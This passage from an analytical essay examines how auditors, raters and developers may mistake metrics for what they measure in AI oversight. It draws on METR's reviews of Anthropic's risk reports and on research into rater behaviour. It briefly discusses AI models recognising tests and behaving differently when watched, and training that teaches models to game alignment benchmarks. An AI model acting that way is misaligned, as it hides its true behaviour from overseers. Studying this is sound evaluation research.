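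In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor guide to compliance because applicants may not know that software rejected them, especially if the employer never posted a notice.

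These figures show weak enforcement, but not surrogation. A job applicant who reads a ratio of 0.8 usually has no information about what the ratio omits, so the second condition of the working test fails. An employer may have that information in its records, but it benefits from believing that its tool is fair, so the fourth condition fails.

Surrogation could still affect whether an employer thinks the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. So the employer has to know how much weight its recruiters give the score. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, people gave extra weight to whichever quality was presented as a number, without seeming to regard it as more important. A recruiter with the same habit could sincerely report that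 the score is one factor among many, and her employer could wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't need an audit. Nobody appears to have tested how often this happens.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's job was less mechanical. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through eight numbered claims that the risk from misalignment is low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Part of the argument rests on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which measures whether a model has such aims. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour on a test weaker evidence that a model is aligned.

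Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

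An auditor who had confused the measure with the construct would have found it hard to write this. She would have taken a favourable assessment to mean the models were aligned, or a weak one to mean they were dangerous. The reason for the low rating also matters in practice, because limited capabilities stop being reassuring once the next model is more capable.

METR made the same separation in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Some of its evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey showed little, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed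 with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

A single missing answer can matter in a small survey. If all 20 employees in a random sample say that a model can't do their job, the true share of employees who think it can might still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit). If one of the 20 had not answered, but would have said that it can, the limit would rise to 22%.

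In November, METR reviewed the new report's section on automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two conclusions would seem contradictory to someone who equated the threshold with danger.

| Review | What METR had to work with | Its view of the risk | Its view of the company's evidence or threshold |
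|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The report and some non-public material | Very low | Evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| October, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

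### What made this possible

METR's October review was among its most critical, yet it relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so deep access doesn't explain METR's candour. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Their limited access was still useful, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

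A better explanation is that METR's mandate was to assess an argument, which let it accept the conclusion but reject the reasoning. An auditor who only has to confirm an impact ratio of 0.80 has nowhere to report that the tool seems to pick women at random. METR also had its own tests of the same model, so when it found Anthropic's survey weak, it could use those instead of accepting the company's figures or giving up.

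METR's freedom to publish was more limited. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. A company that behaves well once may not do so again, and readers can't learn much about how often auditors are candid if companies can block the harshest reviews.

All three reviews involve the same auditor and the same client, so we can't tell from them which of these conditions mattered. METR may also attract people who enjoy finding flaws in arguments. Still, auditors don't always surrogate, even when the company under review has supplied much of the evidence.

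### The measurement trap

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that better tests alone can't fix AI oversight. Developers train their models for whatever evaluators look for, so regulators gradually learn less from each test. Evaluators usually respond by writing a harder test, which then becomes less informative for the same reason. Volkswagen similarly evaded emissions rules with software that recognised an official test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Gasser and colleagues add that an AI model may learn to recognise tests and change its behaviour without anyone telling it to.

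They therefore want regulators to examine their own instruments as closely as they examine AI systems. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and gains on a test that don't show up in use. They propose that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still works. They also recommend replacing a single score with several measures that constrain each other. For hiring tools, these would cover accuracy and stability across different sets of applicants as well as equal selection rates. Checking accuracy separately for each sex would reveal the problem with the tool in the earlier example.

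Goodhart's law is enough to cause this problem, but surrogation would make it harder to correct, because a surrogating auditor wouldn't think to ask whether the test still works.

Gasser and colleagues overstate how directly models adapt when they write that benchmarks become "direct inputs to the reward function". This is true only when a developer trains on the benchmark or something close to it. A model can't have learned a new test that an auditor writes, keeps secret and runs only once, although it may still recognise that it is being tested. Gasser and colleagues have a stronger case for public benchmarks, and they cite OpenAI's disclosure that several had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the top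 for the tests to distinguish them.

### The case for fixed measures

One argument for fixed measures is that without them, nobody can compare auditors or hold them to account. If one auditor calls a model's risk "low" and another calls a different model's risk "moderate", the models may differ, or the auditors may just use the words differently. A company could then shop around for a lenient auditor. The Comptroller could identify the city's weak enforcement of Local Law 144 because the law contains definite requirements. An official whose only duty was to ensure that hiring tools were "fair" would have been much harder to fault.

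Auditors are hard to compare by outcomes when the harm is rare. Suppose one auditor gives each of ten models a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If the risks are independent, the probability of no catastrophe that year is 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second. A year without a catastrophe therefore favours the second estimate by only about 1.1 to 1.

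Readers often can't check the reasoning either. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't see much of the evidence behind them.

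Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop out of opaque judgement. But she also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught a model to game them. If she is right, regulators could use a fixed measure of that risk to compare how well auditors apply it, but the measure itself may not work.

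The reply is strongest for things an auditor can define precisely, such as whether a company ran a test and on what data, and much weaker for the overall verdict. Even for the verdict, a regulator could specify the questions and the form of the evidence without prescribing the answer, and could set rules in advance for changing the measures. Gasser and colleagues give a medical example, in which the maker of an AI device files a plan with the US Food and Drug Administration describing how the device will change and how the maker will check each change.

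### The auditors due by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire by 31 December an external auditor "to monitor model safety" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also agreed to form internal safety teams by then and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by the January deadline to review compliance.

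The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but that will show very little about whether its models are safe. Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. If the auditors' job becomes confirming that a company meets its own minimum standards, their work will resemble a bias audit more than METR's reviews.

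The companies will choose their own auditors, which is a concern because the disclosure checklist made financial auditors more lenient mainly when management had hired them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions that could help, such as requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic has also begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. The accord doesn't appear to require as much of the other five companies.

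### The experiment that would help most

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on people who audit or regulate AI. The most informative experiment would test whether certifying a model against a minimum standard changes what an auditor believes about its safety.

Experienced auditors would each read safety files on two models. Both models would meet the standard, but each file would describe a problem that the standard doesn't cover, trivial in one file and serious in the other. The researchers would vary which model had the serious problem. Half the auditors would certify each model against the standard and then rate its overall risk from 0 to 10. The other half would see the same test results without the standard, write a reasoned judgement of each model and rate its overall risk on the same scale. The researchers would pay all the auditors a flat fee, so none of them would have a client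 to please.

Let D be an auditor's risk rating for the model with the serious problem minus her rating for the other. The effect of the standard is

average D without the standard − average D with it.

If D averaged 3 points without the standard and 1 point with it, certifying would have reduced the auditors' response to the serious problem by two-thirds. The researchers would then ask the auditors for a private estimate of each model's risk, and pay them more the closer they came to the view of specialists who had studied the file at length. If the certifying auditors' private estimates differed by 3 points, they had seen the danger but thought the official question was only about the standard. If the estimates still differed by only 1 point, surrogation would be a likely explanation, but the researchers would have to check that the auditors had read about the problem.

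If D had a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment would need about 28 auditors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.5 points. Fifty-six experienced AI auditors may be hard to find, but financial auditors would be a poor substitute because many couldn't tell a serious problem with a model from a trivial one.

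## Remedies that change how evaluators work

An organisation that suspects its evaluators of mistaking a score for safety can change what they see or how they work. To change how they work, it could let them choose the goal, have them explain their judgements, give them more time, or pay them differently. Research on managers gives each remedy some support, but each depends on conditions that people who evaluate AI often don't meet.

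### Choosing the goal

Choi and colleagues (2013) found that managers surrogated less when they helped select the firm's strategy. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy, a key part of selecting one, had no detectable benefit. They conclude that involvement in the actual choice appears to be "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for reducing surrogation. It can't be necessary in general, because Bentley's chess players didn't choose a goal but still avoided surrogation when their boss read their explanations.

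Deliberation makes people think about the construct, so it should have helped if they surrogated only because the construct is hard to bring to mind. Choosing may also make people more committed. A manager who has picked good service over low prices has a personal reason to remember that the survey score only stands for good service.

People can also become committed to a measure instead of the strategy. Akinyele summarises the 2013 finding as a reason to involve managers in choosing the measures, but it concerned the choice of strategy. A developer who designs her own safety benchmark may become attached to it and notice its faults more slowly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Don’t Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* quotes William Tayler and his co-author, who advise firms to involve people in developing the strategy instead of just briefing them on it. But employees can spend months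 in strategy meetings without any say in the decision, and deliberation alone didn't help.

Contract raters rarely get to choose the goal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons of AI answers. Two outside firms supplied over 6,400 raters from 77 countries, and Nvidia gave the raters guidelines on what to look for, including whether a program had enough comments. Letting the raters vote on what makes a good answer would give each of them almost no influence, and if each used her own definition, the company couldn't compare their ratings.

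Developers have more freedom, and most of the product builders whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used it to decide what to assess before choosing a measure. In a large company, though, the people who define safety may not be the ones who approve a release, and the approvers may not get the benefit of having defined it.

Auditors usually get their definition of safety from a statute or contract. An auditor could still write down what she would count as unsafe before she opens the file, though this is a much smaller decision than choosing a strategy. Nobody appears to have tested whether involving AI evaluators in such decisions reduces surrogation. Developers could easily try it, but it would do little for raters.

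### Explaining a judgement to someone

Bentley's chess players avoided surrogation when their boss could read their explanations, but not when nobody would read them. Strategic Finance describes a similar remedy at the IT help desk that counted closed tickets. Technicians began sending short daily reports, so someone who had closed few tickets could explain that she had been working on a hard one. They no longer felt they had to pick the easy tickets. The reports take time to write and read, so the article suggests that firms that can't keep them up permanently could use them when introducing a new way of evaluating staff.

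*Talking about Performance or Paying for it?* (Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2021) describes a much larger experiment on conversations about work. A German chain of discount supermarkets had judged its store managers mainly on sales and wanted them to focus more on profit. Over three months in 2017, supervisors were supposed to meet some of the managers every two weeks and ask each one what she had done to raise profits, what problems had occurred and what she planned to do next. Some managers could earn a bonus of 5 cents for every euro of profit above 80% of the planned figure. The researchers randomly assigned whole districts to have the meetings, the bonus, both or neither.

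| Group | Stores | Effect on monthly profit per store | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only | 50 | +€1,492 | €362 to €2,623 |
| Bonus only | 51 | +€156 | −€1,050 to €1,363 |
| Reviews and bonus | 63 | −€398 | −€1,356 to €560 |
| Neither | 60 | Comparison group | |

Reviews alone raised profits by about 7%, and each meeting cost less than €40 in staff time. Adding the bonus eliminated the gain, even though the bonus averaged only about €178 a month, or 5.6% of salary. It may have discouraged managers from raising problems. In the supervisors' notes, managers without a bonus mentioned an average of 0.75 problems per meeting, compared with 0.27 for those with one. About 60% of the managers with a bonus never mentioned a problem, compared with 22% of those without. Manthei and colleagues suggest that a manager on a bonus may keep quiet because asking for help could look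 like asking for money.

When the researchers left out reviewed stores that had never mentioned a problem, the estimated effect of reviews with a bonus rose to about 5%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because managers who admit problems may be better managers anyway.

The experiment has other limits. Supervisors held only 3.5 of the six planned meetings on average, and the profit gain disappeared once the reviews ended. The researchers had also registered a second region but left it out of the analysis because senior managers there hadn't backed the project and supervisors held even fewer meetings.

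More importantly, the experiment didn't measure surrogation. The supervisors asked about raising a profit figure, and the researchers judged success by that same figure. If a supervisor asked a safety team every fortnight what it had done to raise the refusal rate, the rate might go up without the model becoming safer. The finding about problems is more useful for AI oversight. A reviewer needs to feel free to report transcripts that contradict the score, and a fairly small bonus may be enough to stop her. Her supervisor should therefore ask where she disagrees with the score, and her answer shouldn't affect her pay.

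### Written reasons in AI rating

Raters of AI answers already write many explanations. For example, Nvidia's raters justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. But Bentley's result depended on the explanation reaching someone who could reward a good reason for departing from the count. Nvidia collected three to five ratings per comparison and kept the three that agreed most, without considering the explanations. A rater who disagreed with the others therefore couldn't save her rating by explaining it well.

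The explanations may also repeat the guide. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier Nvidia project, raters' justifications drew on all five qualities the company used to describe answers, and mentioned verbosity slightly more often than coherence. We can't tell from this whether the raters cared about verbosity or were using the vocabulary they were given. About half of the preference statements gave no reason.

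Raters may also invent reasons for a choice after making it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online workers, who each chose the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. The workers pointed out the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases. One worker had preferred an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

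The true rate of blindness is probably lower than 91%. Some of the undetected justifications drew on the answer the worker had originally chosen, and 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the switches. Some workers may have noticed a switch and said nothing so that they could finish. Many of the choices were probably close, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Still, the experiment shows how easily people can write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make, and those reasons looked no different from genuine ones in length or timing.

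Bentley's remedy can still work if people are partly wrong about their own reasons, because having a reader can remove the motive to follow the measure. But such errors make rationales less reliable for detecting surrogation. A rater who chose an answer because it earned more rubric points could sincerely write that it was clearer.

Wu recommends procedures that make raters state their criteria before they commit to a choice. For example, a rater could read the request and write down what a good answer must contain before she sees either answer. If she later chose an answer that lacked it, she or her supervisor could see the conflict. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces surrogation, and a rater who had memorised the rubric might copy it out.

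Language models complicate this further because they can both write and read the explanations. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) screened all its raters' written reasons with an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them. Nvidia also banned its raters from using language models. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) instead deliberately uses model-written rationales for training, because collecting human ones is slow and expensive. Such rationales may help train another model, but they can't make a rater think harder about her own choice.

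*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that people changed their ratings of an answer's plausibility after reading a language model's arguments. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgements about how AI agents handle private information, guarded against this influence by showing raters an AI analysis only after they had submitted their choice and explanation.

In the same project, an AI system read the explanations, scored their quality and checked which answer each one supported. This check could catch a rater who argues for the answer she rejected, as many of Wu's workers did, but not one who follows the rubric and then writes a convincing reason for the same choice. It is also unclear whether raters would feel as free to depart from a rubric if only an AI system read their explanations.

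Asking evaluators to explain their judgements has the best evidence of the four remedies. It especially suits auditors and release reviewers because they make few judgements and usually have a superior who could read their reasons. METR's reviews of Anthropic were written arguments, but they had no comparison group that only filled in a form. Reading every rater's explanations would be expensive, but a company could read a random sample. If it collected 120,000 explanations and read 2% of them at one minute each, the work would take 40 hours. In Bentley's study the boss could read every explanation, so a new experiment would have to test whether the remedy still works when each explanation has only a small chance of being read.

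### More time

The only evidence that slower judgement reduces surrogation is a correlation in the brain-imaging study. No study appears to have varied how long raters had to judge AI answers and then measured surrogation. The nearest experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), gave some people sufficient time for a critical-thinking task and others too little. Those with sufficient time judged relevance, trustworthiness and stance better. Time accounted for about 6% of the variation in evaluation scores that the other factors left unexplained, a modest effect.

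Access to an AI assistant partly offset this benefit. Among people with enough time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those who couldn't use one. The researchers advise caution because the differences between kinds of access were small. But a company that gives its reviewers both more time and an AI assistant shouldn't assume both will help.

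How people use the time may matter more than how much they have. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compared people who had to engage with a task to unlock a chatbot, people who only had to wait about as long, and people who used a standard chatbot. When they later evaluated passages for errors, those who had engaged with the task averaged 17.4 minutes, those who had only waited averaged 20.3, and those who had used the standard chatbot averaged 22.2.

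The researchers then divided accuracy by time. On this measure the engaged group did significantly better than the waiting group at classifying errors, but not at overall judgement or complete diagnosis. Even the significant result is hard to interpret, because the engaged group finished sooner on average. That alone would have given it a lead of about 17% if both groups had been equally accurate. The experiment offers some support for making people do something specific, but it doesn't show that this improves their verdicts.

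Companies also can't identify careful raters by timing them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the fastest rater, a professional reader, because removing that person's ratings changed the overall result no more than removing some much slower raters' ratings did. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) found that large disagreements between raters often came with very short times, but also with times over 1,000 seconds, perhaps because people had lost concentration.

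A minimum time would also create a new measure. If a company required five minutes per answer, raters could simply leave the page open, and supervisors could come to treat five minutes as proof of care. It would be better to require a step that exposes the gap between the score and the construct, such as running a program on a new example or reading three failed transcripts. Auditors and developers could do this within an ordinary review, but many raters couldn't afford to. Raters for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, took about three minutes per comparison. At a hypothetical $1 per comparison, a rater working at that pace would earn $20 an hour, and one who took six minutes would earn $10.

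### Pay and quality checks

Tying pay less closely to a measure changes how people act, as Akinyele's water-plant experiment showed, but its effect on what they believe is less certain. Participants in the 2012 experiments by Choi and colleagues kept favouring a measure after their incentive ended, so a company should avoid tying pay to the measure in the first place.

Raters seldom get a bonus for a high score, because they are judging someone else's work. Their incentive is usually to agree with a reference answer, with other raters or with whoever approves their work. Wu recruited only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier jobs, and *Arguments that Alter Minds* required at least 99%. At 99%, a worker with 100 past tasks can have at most one rejection, and so has good reason to guess what the client wants and give that answer.

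Some checking is necessary, since raters on a flat fee could otherwise click at random. But checking raters against the rating guide can remove those who haven't surrogated. Suppose the guide favours the worse answer in 15% of comparisons. A perfect judge who always reports her own view will match the guide 85% of the time. If the company drops anyone who matches fewer than 18 of 20 reference answers, she has about a 40% chance of passing once and a 3% chance of passing four times in a row. Someone who applies the guide perfectly always passes. The company would end up with raters who follow the guide, even if no rater changed her mind about what a good answer is.

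*HREF* avoided most of this problem by testing raters on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart. Raters had to judge at least 9 of 10 pairs correctly to qualify. A check like this removes careless people without penalising independent judgement on hard cases, but it doesn't show whether the remaining raters can handle those cases.

Selecting for agreement has a similar effect on the data. Suppose five raters score two answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The two who preferred the first answer may have noticed that the second contains a program that deletes the user's files. Nvidia's rule would keep only 2, 2 and 1, so the data would show the second answer as better.

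The rule also makes raters look more reliable than they are. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so the three ratings kept would be unanimous. The effect on Nvidia's data was smaller because the company used a finer scale and sometimes had only three ratings. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and give the filtering as one reason.

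Developers may not notice the damage in their usual figures. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed, and reversing 10% at random lowered a model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Errors from a flawed guide would be systematic rather than random. If the developer also used the guide to label the test data, the reward model's measured accuracy could even rise as it learned the guide's mistakes.

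It would be safer to pay raters for their time and check them on hidden items with independently established answers, such as programs that have passed thorough tests. On some of these items, the guide should favour the wrong answer, so that only raters who notice the mistake pass. This would reward attention to the construct. The method works only where right answers exist, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that for preferences they often don't. For questions of taste or contested values, a company could repeat some items to check consistency, but raters may be consistent only because they are following the rubric.

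Developers' pay is harder to separate from the measure because many of them hold shares in the company whose models they judge. The company can at least keep benchmark scores and release dates out of individual bonuses. Auditors can work for a fixed fee, but they still have an incentive to be lenient if the client decides whether to rehire them. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by choosing the auditor itself.

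Nobody appears to have randomly assigned raters of AI answers to different pay schemes and then checked whether they surrogated. A company could pay one group a flat fee, another for agreeing with the guide and a third for accuracy on verified items. All three groups would then judge new pairs, with the same small reward for being right. If the group paid for agreement kept choosing the answers the guide favoured, even when those answers were wrong, the company would know that checking raters against the guide had changed how they judge, and that dropping the check wouldn't be enough to reverse this.

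## Remedies that change what evaluators see

The reviewer who saw the chatbot's 98% refusal rate might judge it differently if her file contained several scores, or if she could replace a test that no longer fitted. It might also help if the report included what the test missed, or if someone had checked whether earlier scores predicted what happened to users. These remedies change the information she works from but leave her job much the same. Most of the evidence comes from managers, investors and product tests, so applying it to people who evaluate AI is mainly inference.

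### More than one measure

Managers in the experiments by Choi and colleagues surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures. In the article that NZ Herald republished, Harris and Tayler explain that using several makes it obvious that no single one captures the whole strategy. They add that Wells Fargo now uses at least a dozen measures of how well it serves customers. But the bank also abolished its sales goals and stopped paying staff to cross-sell, so we can't tell whether the extra measures helped.

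The remedy probably works only if the measures sometimes disagree. If survey scores and repeat purchases always moved together, a manager could mistake the pair for satisfaction as easily as the survey score alone. Choi and colleagues also varied how many measures determined pay, whereas an AI evaluator usually sees many scores and isn't paid based on any of them.

AI models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single statistical factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 10 benchmarks across 156 language models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the figure at 79.4% for a more recent set of leading models. That implies a typical correlation of about 0.78 between two benchmarks. If scores are normally distributed, two such benchmarks would rank two randomly chosen models differently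 about 22% of the time. Some pairs of benchmarks are much less correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a programming benchmark and one of difficult general knowledge, although its minimum sample for a correlation was only five models.

Two tests of the same ability can correlate highly because both are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. In the earlier model of oversight, where true safety has a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.78 could come from tests with independent errors and an error variance of 0.28, or from tests with an error variance of 1 whose errors have a correlation of 0.56. After averaging twelve tests, a careful overseer's estimate would have an average squared error of about 0.02 with the first kind and 0.37 with the second. According to *BenchScope* (2026), there is no established method for measuring how much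 independent information a benchmark provides.

### Ten tests with the same fault

Suppose that n tests each have an error variance of 1, and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Their average is then as informative as k tests with independent errors, where

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A careful overseer who uses the average has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + k).

| Number of tests | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent tests | Average squared error |
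|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.38 |

Two tests with independent errors are more informative than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. The larger danger is that a dashboard with many tests makes people too confident. If ten tests give an average score of 1, the chance that the system is less safe than average is about 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 16% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. An overseer who counts the tests without considering how they could fail together would miss nearly all of that risk.

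Researchers can measure shared errors directly when they know the right answers, as they often do for language models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine such judges labelled 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

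*SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges that was equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though it still did better than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than giving the same model a new prompt. This suggests that a developer with eight similar benchmarks would learn more from having specialists read transcripts than from adding a ninth benchmark.

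Extra measures can also hide a bad result. Janse (2026), in *The influence of audit quality disclosures on investor perception and investment likelihood*, had 108 people, mostly business students, judge a fictional company from its audit report. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated the accounts' reliability at 3.45 when partners and managers had done 35% of the audit work, and at 0.44 when that share was 10%. Telling participants that the auditors averaged 90 hours of training a year raised the lower rating to 3.20.

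Janse considers the training figure useful context, and well-trained junior staff may do good work. But senior staff had still done only 10% of the audit, and this one reassuring figure almost cancelled the effect of that low share. The groups were small and differed by chance in age and in familiarity with audit reports, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, a developer could plausibly get the same benefit by placing a good privacy score beside a poor score for dangerous advice.

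Evaluators should therefore see scores separately. Averaging the scores hides differences between them that might remind evaluators of the construct. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) points out that averaging also gives too much weight to whatever several benchmarks measure.

Of the three groups, developers have the most freedom to replace a redundant benchmark with a different kind of evidence. Auditors could ask for at least one measure that the developer didn't design. Raters would probably gain the least, because many already score several criteria and may base all the scores on one general impression.

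### Measures that evaluators can change

In the Sydney experiment on flexible measurement systems, Wang and colleagues studied decisions about investing in new products. They used a 2 × 2 design, varying whether the performance measures were flexible and how fast the business environment was changing. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was changing faster and choosing one investment meant giving up another.

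To explain their result in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, the researchers imagine a carmaker that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. If customers begin to care more about after-sales service, a manager who can change her measures can add one for service. She then has to consider whether the feature count still represents innovation, which reminds her that the two are different.

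If this explanation is right, asking whether a measure still fits its purpose may matter more than having the power to change it. A company could ask its release reviewers this about a safety test every few months without changing the test. But managers in the 2013 study by Choi and colleagues got no detectable benefit from deliberating about strategy, so discussion alone may not be enough. Thinking about a measure's faults could work better than thinking about the strategy, because it draws attention to the gap between the two. An experimenter could compare reviewers who may replace a test, reviewers who only assess whether it fits, and reviewers who do neither.

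Both conditions in the experiment are common in AI development. Models improve so fast that a test such as SWE-Bench Pro can stop being informative within a year. A developer who picks one version to release also gives up the others. The finding applies less clearly to a rater who scores a single answer or an auditor who certifies one model, because neither gives up an alternative.

Changing a measure makes results harder to compare. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on an old test, and its successor refuses 91% on a new one. The successor may be worse, or the new test may be harder. If the developer also runs the older model on the new test and it refuses only 85%, the successor is probably better at refusing such requests. Running both tests on the same models for a while takes more work but keeps the results comparable.

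People can also choose the measure that makes them look best. In the model of oversight, suppose a developer runs five tests with independent errors on a system of exactly average safety and reports only the best result. The reported score will average about 1.2, whereas the score from a single test would average 0. A reader who believes this was the only test will overestimate the system's safety, even if she discounts the score for ordinary error.

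A developer should choose a new test before seeing how its model does on it, record the reason for the change, and have someone outside the team approve it. Raters can't each rewrite the rating guide, but a company can collect their objections and issue numbered versions, so that everyone working under the same version applies the same rules. Auditors need discretion to add tests for a danger they notice, but the client they are auditing shouldn't have the same discretion over how it is judged.

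### Numbers with an explanation beside them

A developer could print the limits of a test next to the result, but an experiment on investors shows that the wrong kind of explanation can make people respond more strongly to a favourable number. Brown and Popova (2019), in *How Do Investors Respond to Disclosure of Audit Quality Indicators?*, studied figures that accounting firms could publish about the quality of their own audits. A 2017 working paper, *How do nonprofessional investors respond to disclosure of Audit Quality Indicators?*, gives detailed results for one experiment.

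In that experiment, 114 MBA and accounting students imagined they were shareholders in a software company. Four groups saw six indicators of its audit's quality, which either all improved or all worsened over three years. In the improving version, for example, the share of audits that complied with standards in the audit firm's internal inspections rose from 84% to 94%. Two of these groups also read the audit firm's comments on each indicator. A fifth group saw no indicators. Everyone then rated their support for keeping the auditor on a scale from 1 to 9.

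| | Improving indicators | Worsening indicators | No indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.26 | 5.28 | 6.44 |
| With the firm's comments | 7.41 | 5.23 | – |

The comments raised support by 1.15 points when the indicators were improving, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.070). They made no detectable difference when the indicators were worsening. The gap in support between improving and worsening indicators was 0.98 points without comments and 2.18 with them, but the increase could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.0 (calculated from the published figures). The 2019 article, which reports two experiments, also found that the comments helped only when the indicators were improving.

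The firm's comments were always favourable, even about worsening figures. For instance, it attributed a fall in audit hours to new technology that had automated routine tasks. None of the comments was meant to explain what an indicator failed to measure. The experiment therefore tested persuasion by an interested party, and it can't show whether an honest statement of limits would reduce surrogation. Its results do suggest caution about safety reports in which developers comment on their own scores.

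A general warning may not be enough either. The programmers who supervised a coding agent missed most of the hidden defects, even though their instructions included a warning that the automatic checks were limited. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little. A more specific note, such as "these checks don't test empty files", would at least show people where to look.

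Uncertainty estimates, which few benchmark papers include, address only part of the problem. If a model refuses 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests, a 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from about 97% to 99%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests were sampled, not for attackers who phrase requests differently. A reader could mistake the narrow range for proof that the model is safe.

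It may be better to present the contrary evidence as a number too. People tend to give numbers extra weight, so a written warning beside a percentage is likely to count for less. An evaluation report could list the model's 98% refusal rate for direct requests beside its 70% rate for requests framed as a story. This would be easy for developers to do and for auditors to require. Similarly, raters' guides could show how often each criterion had favoured a wrong answer. But some concerns can't sensibly be expressed as percentages, and a specialist's doubt should stay in the file even if nobody can quantify it.

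### Whether a better score means a better outcome

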